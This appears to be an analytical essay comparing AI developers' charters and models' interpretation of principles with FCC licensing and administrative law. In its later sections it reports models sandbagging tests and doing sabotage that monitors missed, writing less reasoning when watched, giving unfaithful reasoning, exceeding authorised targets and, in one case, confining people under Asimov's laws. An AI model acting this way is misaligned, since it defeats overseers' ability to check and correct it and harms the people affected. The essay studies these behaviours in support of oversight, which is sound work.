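Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, and the jury decided that he had known about the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal (The Free Press Journal, *'The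 Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*), and an antitrust claim was still undecided in May.

The case concerned promises to a charity, so it is not direct evidence of how a court would enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance. But it does show how a time limit can defeat a challenge to gradual change. OpenAI moved towards profit over several years, and someone who waits until the change is unmistakable may be too late to sue.

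OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had founded the rival xAI. He did have a commercial motive, but so did the station that the Supreme Court allowed to appeal in *Sanders Brothers*. The trial also produced Kolter's testimony, which is still some of the best public evidence about how the safety committee works.

### Charters and broadcast licences compared

| | Broadcast licence | Delaware charter | OpenAI's additional terms |
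|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the mandate | The FCC, subject to the courts | The company's directors | The nonprofit's safety committee can overrule them on safety |
| Whether criteria are public | Sometimes, in rules and policy statements | The board must report its own criteria to stockholders | A public report every year on progress |
| Whether outsiders can complain | Yes, by petitioning against a licence | Not in court, unless they own enough stock | They can write to the attorney general, who can go to court |
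| What sanction exists | Loss of the licence, conditions or a shorter term | Whatever a court orders if stockholders win | The committee can halt a release, and the nonprofit can remove directors |
| How the text can change | Congress amends the statute | Directors and stockholders amend the charter | The nonprofit must consent and notify California first |

A public benefit corporation faces nothing like a licence renewal. It can operate indefinitely unless a qualified stockholder sues, and people in the position of WLBT's viewers cannot bring a case.

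A charter is also much easier to rewrite than the Communications Act. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section that required special votes for certain charter amendments and mergers. The current law has no such section, so a company can leave public benefit status under the ordinary rules for amending a charter unless its own charter makes that harder. According to documents that Willison (2026) describes, Anthropic has already changed its mandate from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in its 2021 charter to the long-term benefit of humanity in later versions. The change probably matters little in practice, because neither phrase would settle whether to release a particular model, but it shows that the company can revise its own mandate, which a station could never do.

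A private mandate has one advantage over a licence. No federal commission can use Anthropic's charter to punish it for what its models say about the President. OpenAI's agreement carries slightly more risk of political retaliation, because it gives an elected attorney general some influence over the company. But the attorney general cannot refuse the company a licence, and a dispute about the agreement would go to court.

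### Willing and unwilling directors

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic defends the public benefit form by saying it gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh the company's public purpose alongside returns to stockholders. This is reasonable, because a board that wants to delay a dangerous model can say openly that it is protecting the public and doesn't have to invent a commercial reason. The charter may also help the company recruit directors and staff who would want such a delay.

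But the latitude is just as useful to directors who don't want to delay. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. A charter like Anthropic's allows directors to accept that cost but rarely requires them to.

Someone drafting a charter could make it more demanding without any change in Delaware law:

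1. State that preventing serious harm comes before profit in decisions about training, internal use and release, and define those decisions.
2. Require a public report every year, measured against criteria that an outside body sets.
3. Let a body with no financial stake halt a release, and give it its own staff and direct access to test results.
4. Require that body's consent to any change in these provisions.
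5. Provide that directors who knowingly disregard the priority have acted in bad faith.

The fifth provision needs careful wording. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so making directors generally liable for damages when they get the balance wrong might mostly deter them from delaying profitable models. Limiting liability to decisions that put the public at risk would reduce this problem, though some good candidates might still refuse to serve on the board.

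Even a very strict charter binds only the company that adopts it. If five companies can build the same dangerous model and four have directors who would hold it back, the public is exposed as soon as the fifth releases it. The other four may then decide that waiting loses them customers and protects nobody. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will not unilaterally slow frontier AI development. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing seems to go further. The two are consistent only if he meant that Anthropic would hold back a model it considered unsafe, not that it would let less cautious companies overtake it. A statute such as SB 53 can at least impose the same duties on all the large developers it covers, regardless of their charters.

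## Having an AI system apply an open-ended instruction

An AI system trained on written principles has to interpret them for every request, usually with nobody reviewing the result, whereas a company's directors interpret their charter when they have a large decision to make. Researchers have tested how consistently models do this by giving several of them the same principle and conversation and comparing their verdicts.

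### How principles get into a model

The best-known training method of this kind is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe its two stages:

1. The developer starts with a model that follows instructions even when they are harmful, and gives it harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, picked at random, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds with different principles, the developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers, along with some helpful ones.
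2. The new model writes pairs of answers. A model then picks the answer in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle, and the developer uses these choices to train the new model further.

A model therefore interprets the principles at both stages, before the public uses the product. If it reads "harm" as physical injury in one case and includes hurt feelings in the next, the developer rewards different behaviour under the same words. Researchers also use models to check finished answers against principles. *Reflect* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score each answer from 1 to 5 on every principle in a list of ten or twelve.

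### Five models and 56 principles

He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Each original principle was an instruction to choose between two answers, for example by picking the one that most encourages freedom and equality. They rewrote each as a requirement for a single answer, such as "Your response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit."

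They then asked five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) whether the chatbot's answers complied in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Each model judged 1,000 conversations against all 56 principles, and 5,000 against the five principles that had caused the most disagreement.

On 20 of the 56 principles, the five models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. They split on the principle about humanity's benefit in 86 per cent of conversations and on one about recognising universal equality in 94 per cent, but on respect for freedom of thought and religion in only 21 per cent.

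A count of split verdicts treats one dissenter the same as two. The researchers therefore also measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which for yes-or-no verdicts is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges who answer yes. If all five agree, H is 0. If they split 4 to 1, p is 0.8 and H is 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. A 3 to 2 split gives 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, which an even split would produce.

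Across all the conversations, this figure averaged 0.81 for the equality principle and 0.76 for humanity's benefit. Different problems can produce the same average. An average of 0.72 could mean that the same model dissented alone every time, or that the judges split 3 to 2 in about three-quarters of the conversations and agreed in the rest. A drafter would look for an odd model in the first case and a troublesome type of conversation in the second.

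### What the models were disagreeing about

The figures for humanity's benefit may reflect disagreement about how to judge answers to which the principle is irrelevant, rather than rival ideas of what is good for humanity. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains how to turn a spreadsheet into a PDF. One judge might rate the answer as compliant because it is harmless and useful, and another as noncompliant because instructions about a spreadsheet indicate no desire at all. The prompt allowed only yes or no, with a confidence score, so a judge could not answer that the principle was irrelevant.

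So some of the measured disagreement is probably about how to handle a principle that is irrelevant to the conversation. Rewriting the original principles as duties may have increased the disagreement, since a model can often tell which of two answers is better without knowing how good an answer has to be. The FRC had the same experience with its comparative test in 1928. Constitutional AI also picks principles at random without checking that they apply, so the problem of irrelevant principles is not limited to this experiment.

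The models also differed in how they read the words. He and colleagues told them to read each principle either narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its text, or broadly, by its purpose. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the verdict the model gave with neither instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, but not on every principle. Most of them read a ban on offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. The broad reading always prevailed on the principle of minimising existential risks.

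A broad reading can give an instruction more force than its author expected. Researchers reproduce a 2024 exchange in which GPT-4 had to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. It acknowledged that imprisonment could count as harm, but still took "no new action" to release them after the researchers told it that sixteen hours had passed and one passenger was crying.

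### Prescribing a way to read

One remedy is to keep the principle unchanged and tell every model how to interpret it. He and colleagues wrote twelve such instructions, mostly based on the canons that American judges use to interpret statutes, and tested them on the five principles that the models had disagreed about most. The table shows average entropy across the five models.

| Principle | No instruction | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
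|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55: treat any list as complete | 0.79: read narrowly |
| Desire solely humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57: give every word some effect | 0.71: three different instructions |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43: treat any list as complete | 0.67: do not extend to cases left out |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40: read for purpose, or reconcile all the parts | 0.55: treat any list as complete |
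| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42: reconcile all the parts | 0.57: give a repeated word one meaning |

Every principle had at least one instruction that clearly helped, but no instruction was best for all of them. The instruction to treat lists as complete worked best for two principles and worst for another. An instruction could also create disagreement in conversations where the models had agreed. For the principle about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions did more good than harm by the researchers' measure.

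Even the best instructions left much disagreement. Choosing an instruction is also a substantive decision, because a narrow reading and a broad one can require opposite answers. Justices Frankfurter and Murphy disagreed in *NBC* partly because they read the same Act differently, and telling both to read it Murphy's way would have changed the outcome.

### Rewriting the principle

The other remedy is to reword the instruction, much as the FCC moved from the phrase "public interest" to criteria. He and colleagues had a small model propose new versions of five principles and kept those that reduced disagreement. In one approach they only prompted the model with difficult conversations. In another they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement between readings and, to a lesser extent, for staying close to the original wording.

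Average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" was reworded as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". These figures come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each conversation under all twelve reading instructions, not from the panel of five models. An average of 0.413 would result if only one of the twelve readings differed from the rest in every conversation. An average of 0.033 would result if one differed in about 8 per cent of conversations and none did in the others.

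The experiment shows that rewording a principle can make one model's verdict depend less on how the model reads it. It does not show that different models would then agree. The equality principle, for example, was the most stable of all 56 when Qwen2.5-32B read it in different ways, but it divided the panel of five models more than any other. Conversely, two of the five rewritten principles were among those the panel had disputed least.

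### Why agreement is not correctness

Entropy measures only how much the judges agree, so a four-to-one split has the same entropy whether or not the majority is right. Rewriting a principle can also produce agreement by changing what the principle requires.

One original principle required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten version only forbids an answer to "promote or condone" them. (The paper's discussion swaps the two, but its full list of principles confirms which came first.) Suppose a student asks how medieval courts used torture, and a chatbot gives an accurate account without comment. Read literally, the original principle rules out that answer, while the new version allows it. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, but the rewrite also removed the duty to oppose torture.

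The new version may well be better, since few people want a condemnation of torture attached to every history answer. But the change is a policy choice, and it was made by a program optimizing only for agreement. The researchers did ask seven people whether the rewrites had substantially changed the meaning. Most thought this one had not, though they were less sure about it than about the rewrite on threats to humanity, which received the maximum score.

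The prompted approach produced a much worse example. It turned a duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a duty to include at least one original "song or rhyme" that promotes positive behaviour. The rule is easy to apply consistently because almost any judge can tell whether an answer contains a song, but it has very little to do with the original goal. The FCC's points formula for owner-managers had a similar fault. Anyone scoring the same applicant would get the same result, but the FCC could not show that the formula picked better broadcasters.

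Checking for this requires cases where the drafter already knows what result the principle should give. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on a varied set of cases.

### When principles conflict

He and colleagues tested principles one at a time, but a developer's constitution contains many, and they can favour different answers. If someone has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts. Whoever picks between these replies decides which principle matters more. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "alignment discretion" and set out to measure it in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

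For each pair of answers, they first established which one each principle favoured. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. There is conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. The researchers then measured three things:

- **Arbitrariness** is how often an annotator (the person or model choosing the better answer) goes against a consensus.
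- **Priority** is how highly the annotator ranks each principle, judging by which ones win when they conflict. The calculation resembles the Elo ratings of chess players.
- **Discrepancy** is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 10 per cent means that they disagree about 21 of them.

They applied these measures to two public datasets of human choices: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which one each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. In the table, a reward model is a model trained on human choices to score answers. Developers then use it to train a chatbot.

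| Annotator | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy with humans, Anthropic data | Discrepancy with humans, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B chatbot, after training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
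| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

In the Anthropic data, human annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to being helpful or protecting free speech, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ranked supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. A developer who gave the same 21 principles to different annotators would therefore get different priorities, none of which the list specifies.

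The reward models learned the human ranking fairly well, but the chatbots trained with them did not. Llama-3 8B had a discrepancy of 69.0 per cent on the Anthropic data before this training and 71.2 per cent after it. This small model may have been bad at comparing answers, since it went against a consensus more often than chance. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a finished chatbot has the priorities of the people whose choices helped to train it.

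"Arbitrariness" is too harsh a name for what the researchers measured in people. Nobody had given the human annotators these 21 principles, so someone who went against the consensus may have had a good reason not on the list. GPT-4o may also have been wrong about which answer a principle favoured. Its own arbitrariness of less than 1 per cent means little, because it was compared with its own verdicts.

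### More detailed instructions and newer models

A longer text does not remove the disagreement. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contains specific rules and examples as well as general principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to three leading models at the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had them judge 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models.

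Any two of the judges agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Claude flagged 48 per cent of the answers as problematic and o3 flagged 36 per cent, so those two would have agreed about half the time if each had flagged answers at random at those rates. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for the three judges.

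In one case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen Z slang and emojis, and it declined. Gemini, one of the judges, accepted the refusal because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back politely, like a conscientious employee. Claude, another judge, objected because the Model Spec also lets users have their own material transformed. The researchers had generated requests that force a choice between values, so the judges would probably agree more often on everyday requests.

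The answer also depends on how a system combines principles. Suppose two principles favour answer A, and a third, which has proved the best guide to people's choices, favours B. A majority vote picks A, while a rule that follows the best guide picks B. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares such methods with giving a model the whole constitution. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that different methods agreed only 73 per cent of the time. A drafter who lists principles without saying how to combine them leaves that decision to whoever builds the system.

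Models from 2026 do better when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), models judged whether an answer was an instance of one defined violation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each matched human annotators 87 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81 per cent of the time. These models are newer than those in the other experiments, which may explain some of the improvement.

Measures of agreement between graders are easy to misread. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal work, four judge models ranked the systems in almost exactly the same order, but judges can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about many individual answers. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded legal reasoning, and their agreement about conciseness was barely better than chance. So was the human graders' agreement on the same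 statistic, although the humans' marks were within one point of each other 91 per cent of the time. A statistic that corrects for chance can make close agreement look poor when nearly all the marks are similar.

### Trying out a text before adopting it

These experiments suggest that model judges could be used to find unclear wording before anyone has to obey it. Dong and colleagues tested this on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies. For each policy, 30 American adults, balanced by party, judged how it applied to every case. Each person saw two policies, so about 300 people took part. The researchers also had a model play 30 stakeholders, each of whom judged all 20 policies.

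The simulated stakeholders' ranking of the policies by ambiguity correlated moderately with the human ranking (0.48, where 1 is a perfect match). Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. Drafters should therefore have the model apply the text to difficult cases, and still have people check the results.

The same study casts some doubt on the political argument that open-ended wording helps people who disagree support the same phrase. In four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, vaguer statements were no more likely to win support from both opposing groups. However, the study used simulated readers to measure vagueness for those consultations, and members of the public voting on statements are in a different position from senators who need to pass a bill.

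### What nobody has tested yet

No published study appears to have repeated the five-model test, or the ranking of conflicting principles, with the strongest models of 2026. Newer models might agree more because they reason better, or because developers train them on similar material. If similar training explains the agreement, the models could share a mistake that comparing a panel's answers would not reveal.

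He and colleagues did not have people judge the WildChat conversations, so it is unclear whether a human panel would have disagreed any less. They also did not train chatbots with different judges to see whether the disagreements changed how the chatbots behaved. A developer could test the first question by choosing conversations in which the principle clearly matters, giving judges the option to answer that it does not apply, and comparing current models with a panel of people. It could then test the second by training two copies of a chatbot on the same principles, each with a different judge model, and counting how often their answers differed on new requests.

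## Comparing agencies and AI systems as interpreters

A developer that trains a model to do what is "good for humanity" leaves the model to decide most of what that phrase means, much as Congress left the FCC to interpret "public interest." Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, can help people decide what to delegate to AI systems and how to oversee them. Its usefulness for this depends on whether its safeguards still work when the interpreter is an AI system.

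### Caputo's two comparisons

An agency usually knows more about its field than Congress or the courts do, and it may drift from its purpose, for instance through capture. Caputo thinks people who delegate to AI systems face the same two problems. He writes about AI governance decisions, such as how a company should divide its safety testing resources, but his reasoning also applies to other open-ended instructions.

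Caputo recommends delegating for limited purposes and keeping some decisions, such as those about the military use of autonomous AI, under close human control. Where overseers can't judge a decision itself, they can still require the AI system to give its true reasons, follow a set procedure and take account of public comments. For example, an AI system might propose a threshold for when a new model needs a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and one difficulty is that a person who cannot follow the research behind a threshold may approve whatever the system proposes.

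His *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares a model with a judge instead. Both extend patterns to new cases, the judge from past decisions and the model from its training data. Often more than one extension is possible. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a judge should then discard the readings that don't fit past decisions and choose, from those left, the one that puts the law in the best moral light. Caputo compares the search for fit to a model's initial training on a large body of text, and the moral choice to its later training on written principles.

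The legal scholar Cass Sunstein put more weight on analogies between cases, partly because people can agree on a result without agreeing on the reason. They might agree that an internet service should treat children differently, even if some worry about privacy and others about addiction. Caputo would use decided cases alongside written principles and rank some principles above others to settle conflicts between them.

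The comparison with judges is mainly useful for writing a model's instructions. The comparison with agencies is more useful for overseeing the model, because administrative law is designed for interpreters that may go wrong. The table pairs its main safeguards with their closest AI equivalents.

| Safeguard | For an agency | Nearest version for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and record | A decision that a court can test against the evidence | The model's written reasoning and a log |
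| Public comment | Notice of a proposed rule and answers to serious comments | Consultation on the developer's principles |
| Precedent | Earlier decisions that the agency must follow or explain abandoning | Training data and decided example cases |
| Appeal | An independent court | Another attempt, a second model or the developer's staff |
| Removal | Dismissal of officials | Withdrawal or retraining of the model |
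| Correction by the legislature | A new statute | A rewritten principle |

### Whether a model's reasons are its real ones

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Caputo suggested that reading the chain of thought and studying the model's internal workings could give the public a better guarantee than it gets from human agencies. But researchers have repeatedly found that the written reasoning leaves out what produced the answer.

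*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. In one experiment, researchers added a hint to the question that suggested an answer. Models usually adopted that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In another, a model given a trigonometry problem worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4 and invented arithmetic that led to it. These are older models, and hint tests may overstate the problem. Even so, about a fifth of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as an account of how a model reached its answers.

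Models that judge other models' work have a similar fault. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that when researchers changed the labels on the work AI judges were assessing, the judges often gave explanations that rationalised their verdicts. More structured prompting helped, but the study covered only summarisation and gave no confidence intervals.

An explanation can still be useful if it helps someone predict the next decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and for explanations. Other models then predicted what each would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers scored the explanations like this:

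(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, errors fall by a quarter and the score is 25 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, but 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong.

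GPT-5.2 produced one of the misleading explanations. Given a choice between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women, it let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it steered into the men. A court could catch an agency reasoning this way, but only if someone brought it both cases.

The reliability of models' written reasoning also varies widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on training method than on size. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that a model may also keep writing long after reaching an answer. This is a particular concern for open-ended mandates,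 because a model can probably label many answers "harmful" without reasoning in writing.

The newest models may be harder to check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) found that people could generally follow the reasoning of several leading models and reach the same answers from it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a further finding that telling the model about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less. Officials who expect a court to read their memos may also write less in them.

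Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Outsiders also can't reproduce the reported scores without a model's raw reasoning, which developers have shared only to a limited extent.

A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of what caused its decision. They can still serve part of the purpose that reasons serve in arbitrary-and-capricious review, because a reviewer can check them against the facts and against other decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested AI on an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, notes that models tend to cite irrelevant or non-existent legal provisions, errors that a reviewer can detect by looking up the provisions.

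An agency that gives a reason in one case has to follow it in the next or explain why not, whereas a model's explanation to one user normally has no effect on its answer to another. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, suggests training them so that their behaviour on related cases matches the reasons they gave. If that worked, the reasons a model gave in one case would constrain its answers in related ones.

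### Comment, precedent and appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic have both consulted members of the public about the values their models should follow. Neither had fully used the results when Caputo wrote *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. Anthropic's exercise adopted the principles that a majority favoured and left minority views aside. Unlike an agency making a rule, a developer can ignore a serious objection without giving a reason, and no court will make it reconsider the principles.

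Consulting people only about a principle's wording would not be enough, because they can't know how a model will interpret it. Caputo proposes that a model generate cases to test each principle and that members of the public decide them. If participants split evenly on whether a particular refusal is fair, the developer learns much more than it would from a vote in favour of "fairness". Developers could adopt this fairly easily, but it would be a safeguard only if they also had to respond to what people told them.

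Caputo's comparison of training data with precedent is weaker. A precedent counts because a court had the authority to decide the case. The text in a training set can come from anyone, and the most common view in it tends to prevail. Example cases that people have decided are closer to precedent, but a judge also explains which facts mattered. If reviewers approve an answer about drug doses for a nurse and reject the same answer for a 14-year-old boy, the model might learn to respond to the user's age, occupation or spelling. Caputo accepts that nobody can fully predict which similarity a model will pick up from its examples.

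A developer could still follow precedent more strictly than the FCC did. It could keep a few thousand decided cases, run every new version of the model on all of them, and publish an explanation for each verdict that changed.

Appeals are harder to reproduce in AI systems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a user who disagrees with a chatbot can ask again and may get a different answer. This rewards persistence whether or not the user has a good case. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a legitimate question 30 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks up to three times has a 97 per cent chance of an answer (1 − 0.3³). If the model refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time, asking up to three times raises the chance of an answer from 10 per cent to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

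A second model could review the first model's decisions. Caputo calls this "alignment by proxy", and warns that developers then have two models to align while people see less of how the system works. Because models often disagree about vague principles, a reversal might show only that the second model interprets them differently. The developer's staff could hear complaints, but they would be more like FCC commissioners reviewing a staff decision than a court. A proper appeal needs an outside body that can order a different result. That body could hear only a small share of cases, so it would have to concentrate on serious ones, such as a refusal of credit or benefits.

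### Removal and correction

A developer can withdraw a model from its own service at any time. But the power to remove an official also works as a threat, because officials may behave better if they fear losing their jobs. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law also disciplines people who act for others by making them liable for misconduct. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, says it is unclear how fines or social disapproval could work on an AI system. The penalty therefore has to fall on the developer, which can change the model.

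A model has even less protection from its developer than an FCC commissioner has from the President. That is useful if the model turns out to be dangerous, but it also means nobody can rely on the model as an independent check on its developer.

Correcting an interpretation is technically easier with AI, because a developer can rewrite the principle and retrain the model. Congress can overturn a court's reading by passing a statute, and Caputo points out that judges then draw on the correction in later cases. But Congress may not have the votes, as happened when it tried to save the fairness doctrine.

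After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. These are the company's own figures, and the two models differ in many ways, but the results suggest that a developer can greatly reduce a known fault from one model to the next.

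However, a company correcting its model has less democratic authority than Congress has when it overrules the FCC, because the company's managers decide what the standard should require, rather than elected representatives.

### Scale, shared errors and hidden decisions

In the 1970s the FCC received a few thousand renewal applications a year. Suppose a model makes 10 million decisions a day and misreads its instructions in one of every 1,000, or 10,000 times a day. If one person can review 100 decisions a day, reviewing them all would take 100,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain one mistake on average, but would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Kolt warns that traditional monitoring may fail when AI systems work at such speed and scale.

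Copies of a model also share its errors. If 1,000 officials each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a clause, about ten will misread it, and comparing their decisions with everyone else's may expose the mistake. If 1,000 offices instead use one model with the same chance of error, the average number of misreadings is still ten. Every office will most likely read the clause correctly, but if the model misreads it, all 1,000 offices will get it wrong, leaving no correct decisions for comparison.

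The FCC also applied one reading to the whole country, but its commissioners could dissent in public. Caputo sees some benefit in a model's consistency because it makes decisions more predictable, but he worries that a uniform reading will miss meanings that a varied group of people would notice. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that mechanical consistency makes AI judging much less acceptable when a case depends on values. However, a developer that finds a shared error can correct it in every copy it controls.

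Many people affected will never know that a model made a decision. A chatbot might leave out a medical treatment because of how it interprets "harm", and the user would have no reason to suspect it. Someone whom the chatbot describes unfairly to another person may not know that the conversation took place. Outsiders can't monitor private conversations as WLBT's viewers monitored its broadcasts, so complaints will miss many errors. To find them, a developer would have to tell users when a principle had changed or blocked an answer, and let independent researchers examine a random sample of decisions with personal details removed.

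### The developer's interest and the model's ability

FRC commissioners could not have a financial interest in radio, but an AI developer writes the principles, trains the model that interprets them, checks the results and sells the product. The developer might come to treat answers as "helpful" because they keep customers subscribed. Broadcasters had to capture the FCC to get the interpretations they wanted, but a developer controls the interpreter from the start. Outsiders can test for the most obvious bias, favoring the developer, by asking the model to judge the same conduct twice, once attributed to its developer and once to a competitor.

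The gap in ability between an AI system and its overseers may also become larger than any administrative law has dealt with. The FCC's engineers knew more about radio than judges did, but a judge could hear from a rival station's engineers. If a model is better than everyone available to check it, there may be no such expert. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

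OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall, so these results show what it can do under adversarial conditions, not what it usually does. The results still weaken Caputo's claim that procedure can make up for overseers' lack of understanding. Procedure doesn't help if the interpreter can follow it on paper while departing from its purpose. Well-advised agencies sometimes do this already, and a more capable model might do it more often.

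### What reviewers can do with a model but not with a commissioner

ABC had to rely on indirect evidence of the FCC's motive, because nobody can rerun the FCC's April 2026 decision to call in its licences with a different network in its place. A reviewer with a saved copy of an AI model can change only the network's name and compare the decisions, running each version many times because individual answers vary. If the model called in the licences in 60 of 100 runs under one name and 20 of 100 under another, the reviewer would have much better evidence of bias than courts usually get about an agency. This test would require the developer to keep the exact model, its instructions and its settings.

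Reviewers can also test a model before giving it any authority, and on far more cases than the Senate could ask an FCC nominee to decide. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding system, and found roughly half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour as with the previous model.

Even thousands of tests cannot rule out errors. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At 10 million decisions a day, that rate would mean 10,000 mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and says this absence should be considered alongside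 findings on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

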